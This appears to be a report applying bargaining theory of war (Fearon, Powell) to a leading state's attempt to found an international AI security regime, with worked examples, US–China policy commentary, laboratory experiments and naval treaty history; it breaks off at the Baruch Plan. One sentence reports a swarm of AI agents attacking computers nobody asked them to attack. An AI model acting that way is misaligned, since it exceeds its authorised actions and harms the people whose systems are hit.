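# Commitment problems under shifting power when a leading state tries to build an AI security regime

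## Why bargains fail when power is shifting

A commitment problem arises when a deal that two sides both prefer over conflict fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can prevent that. Political scientists have used the idea to explain wars, coups and revolutions. It matters for artificial intelligence because a state that is temporarily ahead in the technology may want to set international rules for everyone while it still has the influence to do so. In this report, a "lead-based regime" is a set of international AI rules founded in this way.

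The United States is currently the most likely founder. After their summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep talking about advanced AI and to open a channel to warn each other of dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

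Suppose the United States offered China a bargain in which China would accept limits on its most advanced AI systems, and the United States would promise to share the benefits of its own systems and never turn them against China. Both might well do better under this deal than in a race that ends in confrontation. But neither government could sue the other for breaking the deal, as a company could over a contract, so each has to judge the offer by what the other will want to do years later, when their relative strength has changed. The rising side in such a bargain is the one whose bargaining power both expect to grow, and the declining side is the one whose bargaining power both expect to shrink. Either may be the current leader. A leader whose rival is catching up is the declining side even though it is still ahead.

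### The puzzle of costly conflict

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that explaining war takes more than showing that leaders may think the gains worth the losses, as many scholars assume. If fighting destroys something, the two sides together have more to share before the fight than after it, and some division of the larger amount must leave both better off. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing on such a division. Brito and Intriligator had made a similar argument in a 1985 article, quoted by the economists Baliga and Sjostrom, in which the expected loser could pay off the expected winner without a war, to the benefit of both.

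Fearon illustrates the bargaining range with two players who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and the fight would cost the two states cA and cB as shares of what is at stake, then both prefer any deal that gives A between p − cA and p + cB. The width of that range is the combined cost of fighting. A lopsided balance of power moves the range without closing it, so the weaker state gets less, but weakness alone never rules out a deal.

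The argument rests on fairly mild assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, even if the states estimate it differently; leaders do not enjoy gambling; and the parties can divide the stakes finely enough, with side-payments if needed. Under these assumptions, several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. One is the explanation people give first for AI, that a state falling behind will strike because it fears attack later. This leaves out why the rising state would attack once it is stronger, if war would still be costly then, and why it would not offer enough concessions today to make a strike pointless.

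Fearon's first answer is private information. States know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians by announcing how good its army was, because they had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining how it planned to win might have helped Russia prepare.

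His other answer is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both sides are fully informed. Germany in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. In principle, Russia could have avoided a German attack by promising not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", since a stronger Russia would have pushed harder whatever it had once intended. On this account, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, not because it expects an invasion or distrusts its rival's character. Fearon adds that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than yield to bigger demands, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to fight now. He thinks this logic made Germany more willing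 to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows why private information and commitment problems should be treated as separate explanations for war. In the usual models of private information, two fully informed states never fight, because the threatened state always prefers to concede whatever is needed to avoid war. Britain in 1939 does not fit these models, because better information brought war closer. The more the British government learned about Hitler's aims, the less willing it became to satisfy them. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that "I don't see any way of accommodating him". An incident channel between Washington and Beijing may usefully clear up misunderstandings, but it does not reduce a commitment problem.

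Fearon also allowed for a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be split, though he found it less convincing. Powell folds it into the commitment problem. Two states that both want an indivisible prize could draw lots for it, with the same odds that war would give them and none of the destruction. It would work like binding arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial. The trouble is that the state that lost the draw could refuse to hand over the prize. (Counts still vary: Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, lists four mechanisms, keeping indivisibility and adding the costs of peace.)

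### What the rising side can credibly promise

Powell's model turns the commitment problem into a test with numbers in it. Two sides, 1 and 2, divide a flow of benefits. Each period brings one unit of whatever they are bargaining over, which might be territory, income or influence. Both value the future less than the present: a unit that arrives next period is worth δ today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The whole flow, from now on, is therefore worth

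B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

The sides can agree on how to split this period's unit. They cannot bind themselves to any split of later ones. Each also has the option of using force, or some other costly move, to secure a share of the flow once and for all. Its lock-in payoff is what it can secure for itself in this way now instead of bargaining, written M1(t) for side 1 and M2(t) for side 2 in period t. If the move is a war in which the winner takes everything, side 1 wins with probability p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefits, then

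M1(t) = p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) and M2(t) = (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

Suppose side 1 is rising, so its lock-in payoff will be higher next period than it is today. Side 2 is strong now and could act immediately. To keep the peace, side 1 has to offer side 2 at least M2(t), and whether it can do so depends on how much it can credibly promise.

Today it can hand over the entire unit, which is worth 1, and no more than that. From next period on, the remaining flow will again be worth B, but side 1 will by then be able to lock in M1(t+1) for itself. It will never settle for less, and side 2 knows it. A promise to leave side 2 more than B − M1(t+1) is therefore empty, however sincerely side 1 makes it. Discounting the future part back to today, the most that the rising side can credibly offer is

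1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)].

If M2(t) is larger than this, side 2 does better by acting now, and the bargain fails. A little algebra puts the result in a more telling form. Since 1 + δB is just B again, the bargain fails when M2(t) > B − δM1(t+1). Move the terms across, subtract M1(t) from both sides, and the result is Powell's inefficiency condition:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the surplus that peace saves. The shift is measured by what the rising side can lock in. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting.

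Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, had already proved a more general version and offered another way to read it. If what the declining side can take now plus the discounted value of what the rising side can take next period exceeds B, no division can satisfy both. Powell also explains why the hope that states with a long future together will learn to cooperate does not help here. That hope comes from repeated games, in which the players face the same situation in every round. In those games the two claims can never exceed the total, and sufficiently patient players can always sustain an efficient deal, but this depends on the balance of power staying constant.

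### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real pair of states. In this example, the rising side's chance of winning a conflict is 0.3 this period and 0.8 in every later period. Conflict destroys 20% of the stakes, and benefits in each period are valued at 0.9 times those of the period before. All values are in units of one period's benefits.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
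|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole flow, B | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 10 |
| Rising side's lock-in payoff now, M1(t) | 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 | 2.4 |
| Rising side's lock-in payoff next period, M1(t+1) | 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 | 6.4 |
| Declining side's lock-in payoff now, M2(t) | 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 | 5.6 |
| Most that the rising side can credibly offer | 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.4) | 4.24 |
| Shortfall | 5.6 − 4.24 | 1.36 |

The declining side can lock in 5.6 but can credibly expect at most 4.24 from the deal, so the deal falls short by 1.36. The inefficiency condition gives the same answer. The shift is 0.9 × 6.4 − 2.4 = 3.36, which exceeds the surplus of 10 − 8 = 2 by 1.36.

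If a court could enforce a deal, the two sides could easily reach one. Any permanent split that gave the declining side between 56% and 76% of each period's benefits would be better for both than conflict. But that would leave the rising side with between 24% and 44%, and from the next period it could get the equivalent of 64% by force. It would then break the agreement, and the declining side can foresee this.

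The rising side would be better off giving up the missing 1.36 than being attacked. It gets 2.4 if the declining side strikes and 5.76 if peace holds on the best terms it can credibly offer, so giving up another 1.36 would still leave it with 4.4. But it has already handed over everything it has this period, and it cannot pledge its future wealth. A remedy has to bring some of that wealth forward or change what the rising side will be able to take later.

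If the rising side starts with a 0.3 chance of winning, the deal begins to fail when that chance rises above about 0.61 in one period, a shift of about 0.31. Below that a bargain is possible, though the two sides may still fail to reach it for other reasons. The size of the shift within a single period matters, so the same climb to 0.8 need not break the deal if it is spread over enough periods.

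Patience makes these bargains more likely to fail, though it usually helps cooperation. One period's benefits matter little to a government that cares about the next hundred periods. As δ approaches 1, Powell's condition for failure is that the shift in the odds, multiplied by the share of the stakes that survives a conflict, must exceed the share that conflict destroys. If conflict destroys 20% of the stakes, the threshold for the shift falls from 0.31 to 0.25.

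A more destructive conflict, by contrast, makes a deal easier to reach. If the shift is still from 0.3 to 0.8 but conflict would destroy more than about 30% of the stakes, the two sides reach a deal, because the declining side has too little to gain from acting.

### What counts as "war"

The mechanism in Powell's 2004 paper applies to any kind of power, whether military, economic, legal or political, so long as using it secures a share of the benefits and wastes some of them. In one of the models that Powell brings together, a rich elite stages a coup during a slump because the poor majority cannot commit to keeping taxes low once the economy recovers. In another, a political party that expects to lose office ties its programmes to rigid procedures it would not otherwise want, so that its successors cannot undo them. Powell thinks the direct evidence for the mechanism is strongest in this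 last setting.

Preventive action is force, sabotage or coercion that a declining side uses to stop a shift in power before it happens, and for AI it includes cyberattacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers strikes on a rival's data centres and gives reasons to doubt they would happen: the countries at the frontier, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons, and policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction. The nuclear point fits the model well, since a war that might turn nuclear destroys far more than 30% of the stakes. It has less force against sabotage that stays below the threshold of war. If a covert operation could win as much as a war while destroying only 5% of the stakes, a shift of about 0.09 would be enough to make the bargain in the example fail. Real sabotage probably wins much less than a war, perhaps only a delay,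 which lowers the declining side's lock-in payoff and makes the bargain easier to save. Whether the lower destruction or the smaller gain matters more will depend on the operation.

Power can also shift without growth. In his 2006 paper, Powell applies the same condition to first-strike advantages. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. If striking first brings a large enough advantage, the decision to negotiate itself causes a large shift in power. Powell finds the same mechanism in bargains over sources of power, such as strategic territory.

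The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a state to impose its preferred outcome on every rival and keep doing so. In the example, this would raise the rising side's chance of winning to 1 and lower its credible offer to 2.8, half of what the declining side could lock in by acting first. Writers on AI who use the theory mostly have this case in mind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state gets there. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) claims that when a state's survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs enough to matter. Powell's result does not support a claim that strong, because its condition compares the size of the shift in power with the cost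 of war. A threat to survival enlarges the shift, but a war for survival between nuclear powers is also ruinous.

### What the model assumes

Powell treats each state as a single decision-maker with one set of interests. He relaxes this assumption in a small model where the faction in power goes to war because victory would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would do better by settling. The assumption is also harder to apply to AI, because much of the relevant activity happens inside companies, and a government that does not know what its own laboratories are doing fits the model poorly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI firms to report serious incidents before they could reliably notify each other.

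In Powell's model, both sides also know the odds, the costs, and how far power will shift. He assumes this to show that bargaining can fail without any misunderstanding, and he does not claim that real crises look like that. Uncertainty can help or hurt the bargain. A rival that doubts the shift is coming has less reason to act, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries, expects such promises to work best on rivals who are worried but unsure. But the bargain can fail even when the shift is uncertain, because the general condition in the 2004 paper uses the expected shift. In the example, a chance of about 62% that the odds jump to 0.8, with no change otherwise, is enough to break the deal.

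The model assumes that the shift in power has an outside cause and that neither side can slow it, share it or trade it away. It also assumes that deterring an attack costs nothing, which real governments know to be false. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might itself drive the United States to war. A long and expensive AI race could lead someone to the same thought, and the inefficiency condition would not account for it.

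*War Is in the Error Term* argues more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so which disputes end in fighting remains partly a matter of chance. Powell's condition is sufficient, but only inside the model, where no efficient equilibrium exists once it holds. Powell acknowledges doubts about whether it ever holds between real states. His models "black box" the shifts in power and do not explain their causes. In earlier work he judged that the shifts produced by unequal economic growth are too small to cause wars in this way, though he admits that plausible numbers for such simple models are extremely hard to find. For the theory to apply to AI, a lead in the technology would have to shift the balance of power much faster than economic growth does.

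## The two promises that a lead-based regime needs

A lead-based regime requires the leader to promise not to exploit its advantage over states that accept its rules, and the rival to promise to keep the terms once it is stronger. The rival's promise is harder to believe if the rival is catching up, because it will later have the power to break its word, while the leader's is harder to believe if its lead is growing.

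### Amodei's entente and his later plan

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a regime of this kind in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply of chips and slowing its adversaries' access to them. It would use the lead to achieve military superiority while offering a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually, the remaining adversaries would do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer. Amodei called this an entente strategy and hoped that democracies could turn a temporary advantage into a durable one.

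The leader's promise is hard to rely on because the adversary has to act first. An adversary that stops competing may never recover its position, while the coalition would deliver its side of the bargain over many years, after it had become too strong for anyone to force it to do so. If the coalition's advantage proved temporary, it would have to worry about whether its former adversaries would keep to the bargain while they closed the gap. Sharing the technology could help them close it faster, as in the bargains over sources of power that Powell analysed.

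In September 2026, Amodei published a different plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI systems are increasingly building their own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked it to attack. Most of the plan concerns companies, which would admit outside evaluators and, within democracies, agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Only the last step is between states. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. According to Aditya Sinha's column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, this step has four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

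The entente asks the rival to stop competing and trust the winner to share, whereas the 2026 plan would have both sides accept limits. Amodei says that the steps need not come strictly in order, so talks with China do not have to wait for superiority. The lowest level also requires little trust, because a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons hardly changes the balance of power and each side has its own reasons to keep it. The commitment problem grows at higher levels because they restrict capabilities that each side might need against the other.

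The lead remains important in both plans. Amodei wants pacing to provide more time without the United States losing its lead. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), restates the last step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules. Sinha objects that Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

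### When the lead shrinks

Suppose China is catching up, so the United States is the declining side. In the worked example, whose figures are only illustrative, the United States can lock in a payoff of 5.6 by acting now, which is equivalent to receiving 0.56 of each period's benefits forever.

If China waits one period, it can lock in 6.4, which is worth 5.76 today, or 0.576 of each period's benefits, even if it gets nothing in the meantime. It therefore needs at least that share to forgo its rise. The two sides' claims add up to 1.136, more than the whole, so no permanent split satisfies both.

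The rival holds out for 0.576 only if it expects the leader to let it rise undisturbed. If it expected an immediate attack, it would settle for as little as 0.24. A rival that doubts the threat of attack will therefore refuse to sign. If it believes the threat, it may sign anything and then, when nobody can enforce the contract, renegotiate once it is stronger.

The leader's promise also becomes harder to believe. Because its advantage will soon be gone, the leader has the most reason to use it while it is asking the rival to accept limits. A rival that opened its data centres to inspectors then might be giving the leader a list of targets.

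Waiting is also easy, because the rival does not have to attack anyone or even reject the regime in public. It can negotiate slowly, or sign the parts that require it to give up little. The sooner it expects to rise, the more it gains by waiting. If the rise were four periods away instead of one, and the rival got nothing until then, waiting would be worth only 0.42 of each period's benefits. Adding the leader's 0.56 gives 0.98, which is less than the total available, so a permanent split becomes possible. If the rival kept 0.24 of the benefits while it waited, the rise would have to be seven periods away for such a split to be possible.

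The leader can try to make waiting less attractive. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. In the example, such a threat would help if it lowered what the rival expected to gain from refusing. Sinha reports a different result from a model of a two-player AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome of the model, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. That outcome disappears when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. Throttling makes the rival less likely to catch up, while fear of losing control of AI makes catching up less desirable.

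### When the lead grows

Now suppose that the United States is pulling away. It becomes the rising side, and its chance of winning a conflict goes from 0.3 to 0.8. The starting chance is low because a lead in AI is not enough to win a conflict until the state has turned it into military or economic strength, and a rival with nuclear weapons may be well able to defend itself today.

The leader's promise of later restraint is the weak one. *Demonstrating Restraint* attributes this to two problems. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. A government with aggressive aims could therefore feign restraint until it had a decisive strategic advantage, then break its promise. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. New officials take over, or the same officials want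 more once they can have it, so even an honest promise is weak evidence of what a much more powerful government will do.

The leader may not want to make such a promise. If it expects to become certain of winning, the leader rather than the rival now gains from waiting, because it can lock in 8 next period, which is worth 7.2 today. It would give up that prospect only for a permanent 0.72 share of the benefits.

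Even a rival that expects to be completely overtaken need not fight. A leader that was certain to win would still lose 20% of the stakes by fighting, so it can credibly offer the rival 2.8, made up of this period's benefits and a share of later ones. Preventive action that succeeds with probability q gives the rival 8q, which is more than 2.8 only if q exceeds 0.35. A rival whose best plan is a sabotage campaign with a one-in-four chance of success therefore does better to accept even this poor deal.

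The threshold of 0.35 applies only if the leader is as generous as it can credibly be. If the leader keeps this period's benefits for itself, the rival can expect only 1.8, and preventive action is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds 0.225. If the rival expects to be left with nothing, any chance of success makes preventive action worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that a failed attack leaves the rival with nothing. Retaliation by a nuclear-armed leader could be worse than that, and fear of it would raise the threshold.

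Preventive action also needs a higher chance of success to be worthwhile when the rival doubts the leader's future power, and *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that adversaries may expect any decisive advantage to be temporary. Suppose the rival in the example sees a 50% chance that the leader will completely eclipse it and otherwise expects the balance to stay as it is. Preventive action is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 67%.

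Extending the lead therefore has a drawback for a state that wants to found a regime. Among its measures on competition with China, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends extending the lead to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations. A longer lead may well bring the rival to the table, but if the lead keeps growing, the rival has less reason to believe the leader's promises.

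### When the sides disagree about the direction

Washington and Beijing may disagree about which of them is rising, and each can find support in the evidence on whether an AI lead shrinks or grows. Kyle Chan, in *China is scared of AI*, writes that American AI companies think rapid self-improvement may be close. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and believe it is a long way off. Meanwhile they hope to narrow the gap, so they see little reason to slow down. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says Chinese strategists hold a similar view. They think they can hold the gap in models to one or two years and make up for it by putting AI to use faster in robots, drones and weapons. Both are outsiders' readings of Chinese thinking, and Beijing may believe something else in private.

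If each side expects its own chance of winning to reach 0.8, each wants 0.576 of the benefits in exchange for giving up its rise. Together they want 1.152, which is more than the total available. Neither has a reason to attack, since each expects to grow stronger, but neither will sign a permanent deal. They may go on refusing until one side learns that its expectation was wrong, which gives that side a motive for preventive action.

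Under these beliefs, each side may see the other's offer as an attempt to hold it back. A Chinese official who thinks China is catching up will suspect that the United States wants to fix the terms now to stop China before it does. An American official who thinks the United States is about to widen its lead will suspect the same motive behind a Chinese proposal for equal limits. If China turns down an American offer instead, the same official may conclude that it is stalling. More information about the other side's intentions would not fully resolve the disagreement, because it is about what the technology will do.

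The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay fits this pattern. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy observer, objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These remarks came through the Global Times, a state newspaper, and a government that simply wanted to keep racing would have said much the same. Still, the theory predicts that a rising side would make this objection.

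Both sides could also fear that they are falling behind. If each expects its own chance of winning to drop to 0.2, each thinks the other can credibly offer it no more than 4.24, and a side does better by acting now if its present chance is above 0.53. At most one side can be above that threshold if they agree about the present odds, but both may believe they are above it if both overrate their own strength.

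### Frozen ranks and equal limits

Some of China's objections apply only to a regime that freezes ranks, meaning one that keeps the leader ahead for as long as the rules last. The naval treaties between the world wars did this openly by fixing the ratio of warships each country could have. A regime can also freeze ranks while appearing even-handed. If both countries halve their rate of progress, the leader stays ahead. Even a full pause has this effect, because each side stops where it is.

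A regime that binds both sides equally sets the same ceiling for each and lets the rival rise to it. In the example with a shrinking lead, suppose this ceiling limits the rival's chance of winning to 0.5 instead of 0.8. Waiting is then worth only 0.36 of each period's benefits to the rival. Added to the leader's 0.56, this brings the total claims to 0.92, which is less than the whole. The leader no longer has to act now, because the rival cannot become strong enough to demand more than the leader would accept giving up.

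The ceiling is less attractive to the rival, which can get at most 0.44 of the benefits under it, while an undisturbed rise would be worth 0.576. A rival confident of rising will therefore accept an equal limit only if it thinks the leader might otherwise interfere, or if it fears uncontrolled AI enough to want the limit anyway. Equal limits are easier to agree on when both sides fear falling behind, since each then wants a rule that restrains whoever is ahead.

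Amodei's plan combines elements of both kinds of regime. A shared ban on AI-assisted bioweapons binds both sides equally, but export controls that keep China behind would make a wider agreement on pacing closer to a freeze. He also proposes a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. Sinha says this is modelled on the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. He objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training an AI system's successor or answering users' questions.

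## What experiments, conflict data and past cases show

Historical cases can't cleanly test the theory, because shifts in power usually coincide with other causes of war and researchers can't rerun a crisis with an enforceable deal. In a laboratory, they can control whether promises are binding.

### Bargaining games for money

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) had pairs of players bargain over 10 points as the leaders of Country A and Country B. In the first of two stages, the countries were equally strong, and a war left each with 3 points after a cost of 2. In the second stage, A was stronger, and a war left A with 5 points and B with 1. A proposed a division in the first stage and confirmed it in the second, and B could go to war at either stage. The computer held A to its first proposal in one set of five rounds, while in another set A could change the proposal in the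 second stage.

When the computer enforces A's proposal, A can keep 7 points and leave B with 3, which is as much as B could get by fighting at once. When A is free to change its mind, B should expect to end up with 1 point whatever A first proposes, so B does better to fight early and take 3. A then gets only 3 points instead of 7, which is why a rising side may want someone else to hold it to its promises.

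The players behaved broadly in line with the theory. Quek found that the commitment problem sharply increased how often they fought. He also varied whether players could see their opponent's cost of war or knew only that it lay between 0 and 4. When power was about to shift, this made no significant difference to how often they fought.

That second result is weaker than it looks, because the design gave private information little chance to cause wars. Without enforcement, the model predicts certain war whether or not the players know each other's costs, so secrecy can't make war more likely. With enforcement, secrecy could cause wars, but the instructions show a cost of 2 points for both players. A player A who knew only the range of possible costs would do best to demand 6 or 7 points, and an opponent with a cost of 2 should accept either.

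The experiment also gave A nothing to offer in the first stage, because the division took effect only at the end. In Powell's model, the rising side can at least hand over one full period of benefits before power shifts. The experiment therefore isolates a severe form of the commitment problem and cannot show how often an early transfer of benefits would have saved the deal.

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested the claim that patience makes these bargains more likely to fail. It used Fearon's version of the model, in which two players divide a new prize every period. The proposer's chance of winning a war rises from 0.3 in the first period to 0.7 afterwards, and a war costs each player 20% of one period's prize. After each period, the computer continued the game with probability 0.3 in one treatment and 0.7 in the other, with 36 students in each. A declining player should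 accept a good first offer if it expects the game to end soon, but reject every offer if it expects the game to last, because it would then spend most of the game in the weaker position.

The students played through the whole set of opponents twice. The first time, they rejected 55% of opening offers in the short games and 54% in the long ones. The second time, they rejected 51% and 63%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The gap in the second run was much clearer when the proposer offered at least 70% of the prize. Players rejected 35% of these generous offers in the short games and 61% in the long ones.

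The model predicted the direction correctly once the players had some practice, but the levels were far off. It predicted no early wars in the short games and nothing but early wars in the long ones. Some of the extra fighting came from low offers. In the second run of the short games, the average offer was 63% of the prize, compared with the model's 73%, and players almost always rejected anything under half. People in the laboratory fight over bad offers for reasons unrelated to shifting power, and governments may do so too.

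Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, also found fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could commit itself. Communication and repeated play reduced the number of wars too, which seems to contradict Tingley. The results may differ because Tingley matched his players anonymously with a new opponent after each game, so nobody could earn a reputation for keeping promises. Two governments that will deal with each other again on many separate issues can earn one, although it is worth less to a state that expects never to need its rival's trust again.

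How far these results apply to states is debatable. Quek paid 50 cents a point, and he argues that such small stakes may understate the effect, since people are likely to be less trusting when betrayal could get people killed. Tingley sees no clear reason why leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students. He also ran the long game with students on a game theory course. Those who had just heard a lecture on repeated games were 9% more likely to reject first offers, though the margin of error included no effect. If that difference is real, people trained to think about strategy may be quicker to fight.

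These are reasonable arguments about the direction of the effect, but they don't show how often states would fight, because the experimenters chose the payoffs. The students also decided alone, within minutes, and had no parliament, generals or allies to satisfy. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people, not only game theorists, notice when a promise is empty and act accordingly.

### What conflict records can show

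Testing the idea on real wars requires a measure of how leaders expected their power to change, but most datasets record only the power that states had. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model that forecasts each state's future power and used the forecasts as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war went up, another state was more likely to start a war against it.

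This is what the theory predicts, but the finding is a correlation, and a forecast from data is only a substitute for what a cabinet believed. States that expect to grow may also provoke their neighbours by pressing old claims or seeking new allies, and a neighbour that attacks may be reacting to that behaviour rather than to a promise it cannot trust. A forecast built on past power can also hardly account for AI, because nobody has yet observed its effect on power.

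*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) shows in theory that unlikely but extreme shifts in power raise the risk of war more than likely but moderate ones. This result bears more directly on AI, since a decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme shift even if the chance of it were small. The paper's historical evidence, on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, concerns a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

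Acquiring nuclear weapons makes a state much harder to coerce almost overnight, yet attacks on nuclear programmes are uncommon, so a coming shift in power does not seem to be enough by itself to cause preventive action. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But the United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, and it let China test a bomb in 1964 after American officials had discussed ways to stop it. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked or considered attacking nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to do so when they felt highly threatened by the particular country seeking the bomb.

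Attacks may also be rare partly because the fear of them stops many programmes before they start. This follows from Debs and Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, in which a state chooses whether to arm, knowing that its rivals may strike if they see it doing so. If they can see everything, the threat of attack deters the state from arming, so power does not shift and there is no war. War becomes possible when the state might arm in secret, because its rivals may then strike on suspicion. The more effective such strikes are, the more often they will hit states that were not arming.

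That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test by counting wars, because either many attacks or few would support the theory. Past cases are more useful when surviving documents show what each side expected and what it was asking the other to give up.

### The naval treaties between the wars

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, reads the treaty as a bargain over future strength itself rather than over what that strength could win. After the First World War Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had announced that it would build one "second to none" and had the economy to do it. Japan was expanding its fleet too. The treaty stopped the race, and by Chadefaux's count it required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished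 ones.

The United States was the rising side, and it gave up ships that would have put it ahead. This made its promise easier to believe than a pledge to use a larger fleet with restraint. Battleships also take years to build, so a government that cheated could not have gained much before the others noticed and responded, which would have made the inefficiency condition hard to meet.

Japan had reason to accept the lower ratio, because without a treaty the United States could have outbuilt it by far more than five to three. The United States and Britain also agreed not to add fortifications to most of their western Pacific possessions, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. This made it hard for either to fight a naval war near Japan, so Japan's smaller fleet could still be the strongest in its own waters.

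The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of American strength in heavy cruisers and got about 60%, with better terms for other ships. The government signed over the staff's objections, and that November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. It walked out of another London conference in January 1936, after the other powers refused to grant it naval equality.

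Japan's break with the treaty does not fit well with a simple commitment story, in which a state grows stronger and breaks a deal that no longer reflects its power. The American economy was still several times larger than Japan's, and the treaty kept the United States from using that advantage. In 1940, with the limits gone, Congress authorised an expansion of the navy by about 70%. A Japanese government that cared only about its long-run bargaining position would have had good reason to stay in the treaty.

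Domestic politics better explains Japan's exit from the naval treaties. The Depression had discredited the politicians who favoured cooperation with the West, the army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and officers who regarded the ratio as a national insult had taken over the naval leadership. By 1934, Japan's leaders wanted different things than they had in 1922. *Demonstrating Restraint* called this a type shift. The naval treaties suggest that such a shift can undo an agreement even when the balance of power still favours keeping it.

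The treaty is weak evidence for Chadefaux's claim that bargaining over power can head off a war. He quotes contemporaries who thought Anglo-American relations were coming to resemble those of Britain and Germany before 1914, but it is doubtful that the two countries would have fought. Both also had other reasons to stop building battleships, which were expensive and which their voters were tired of paying for. The treaty does show that a leading state and two rivals could agree on limits to their most powerful weapons and keep to them for more than a decade. Those limits fixed the three countries' ranking, and they lasted until the lowest-ranked country was no longer willing to accept its position.

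### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for a security regime built by a leading state is the American proposal to control atomic energy. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, beginning with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

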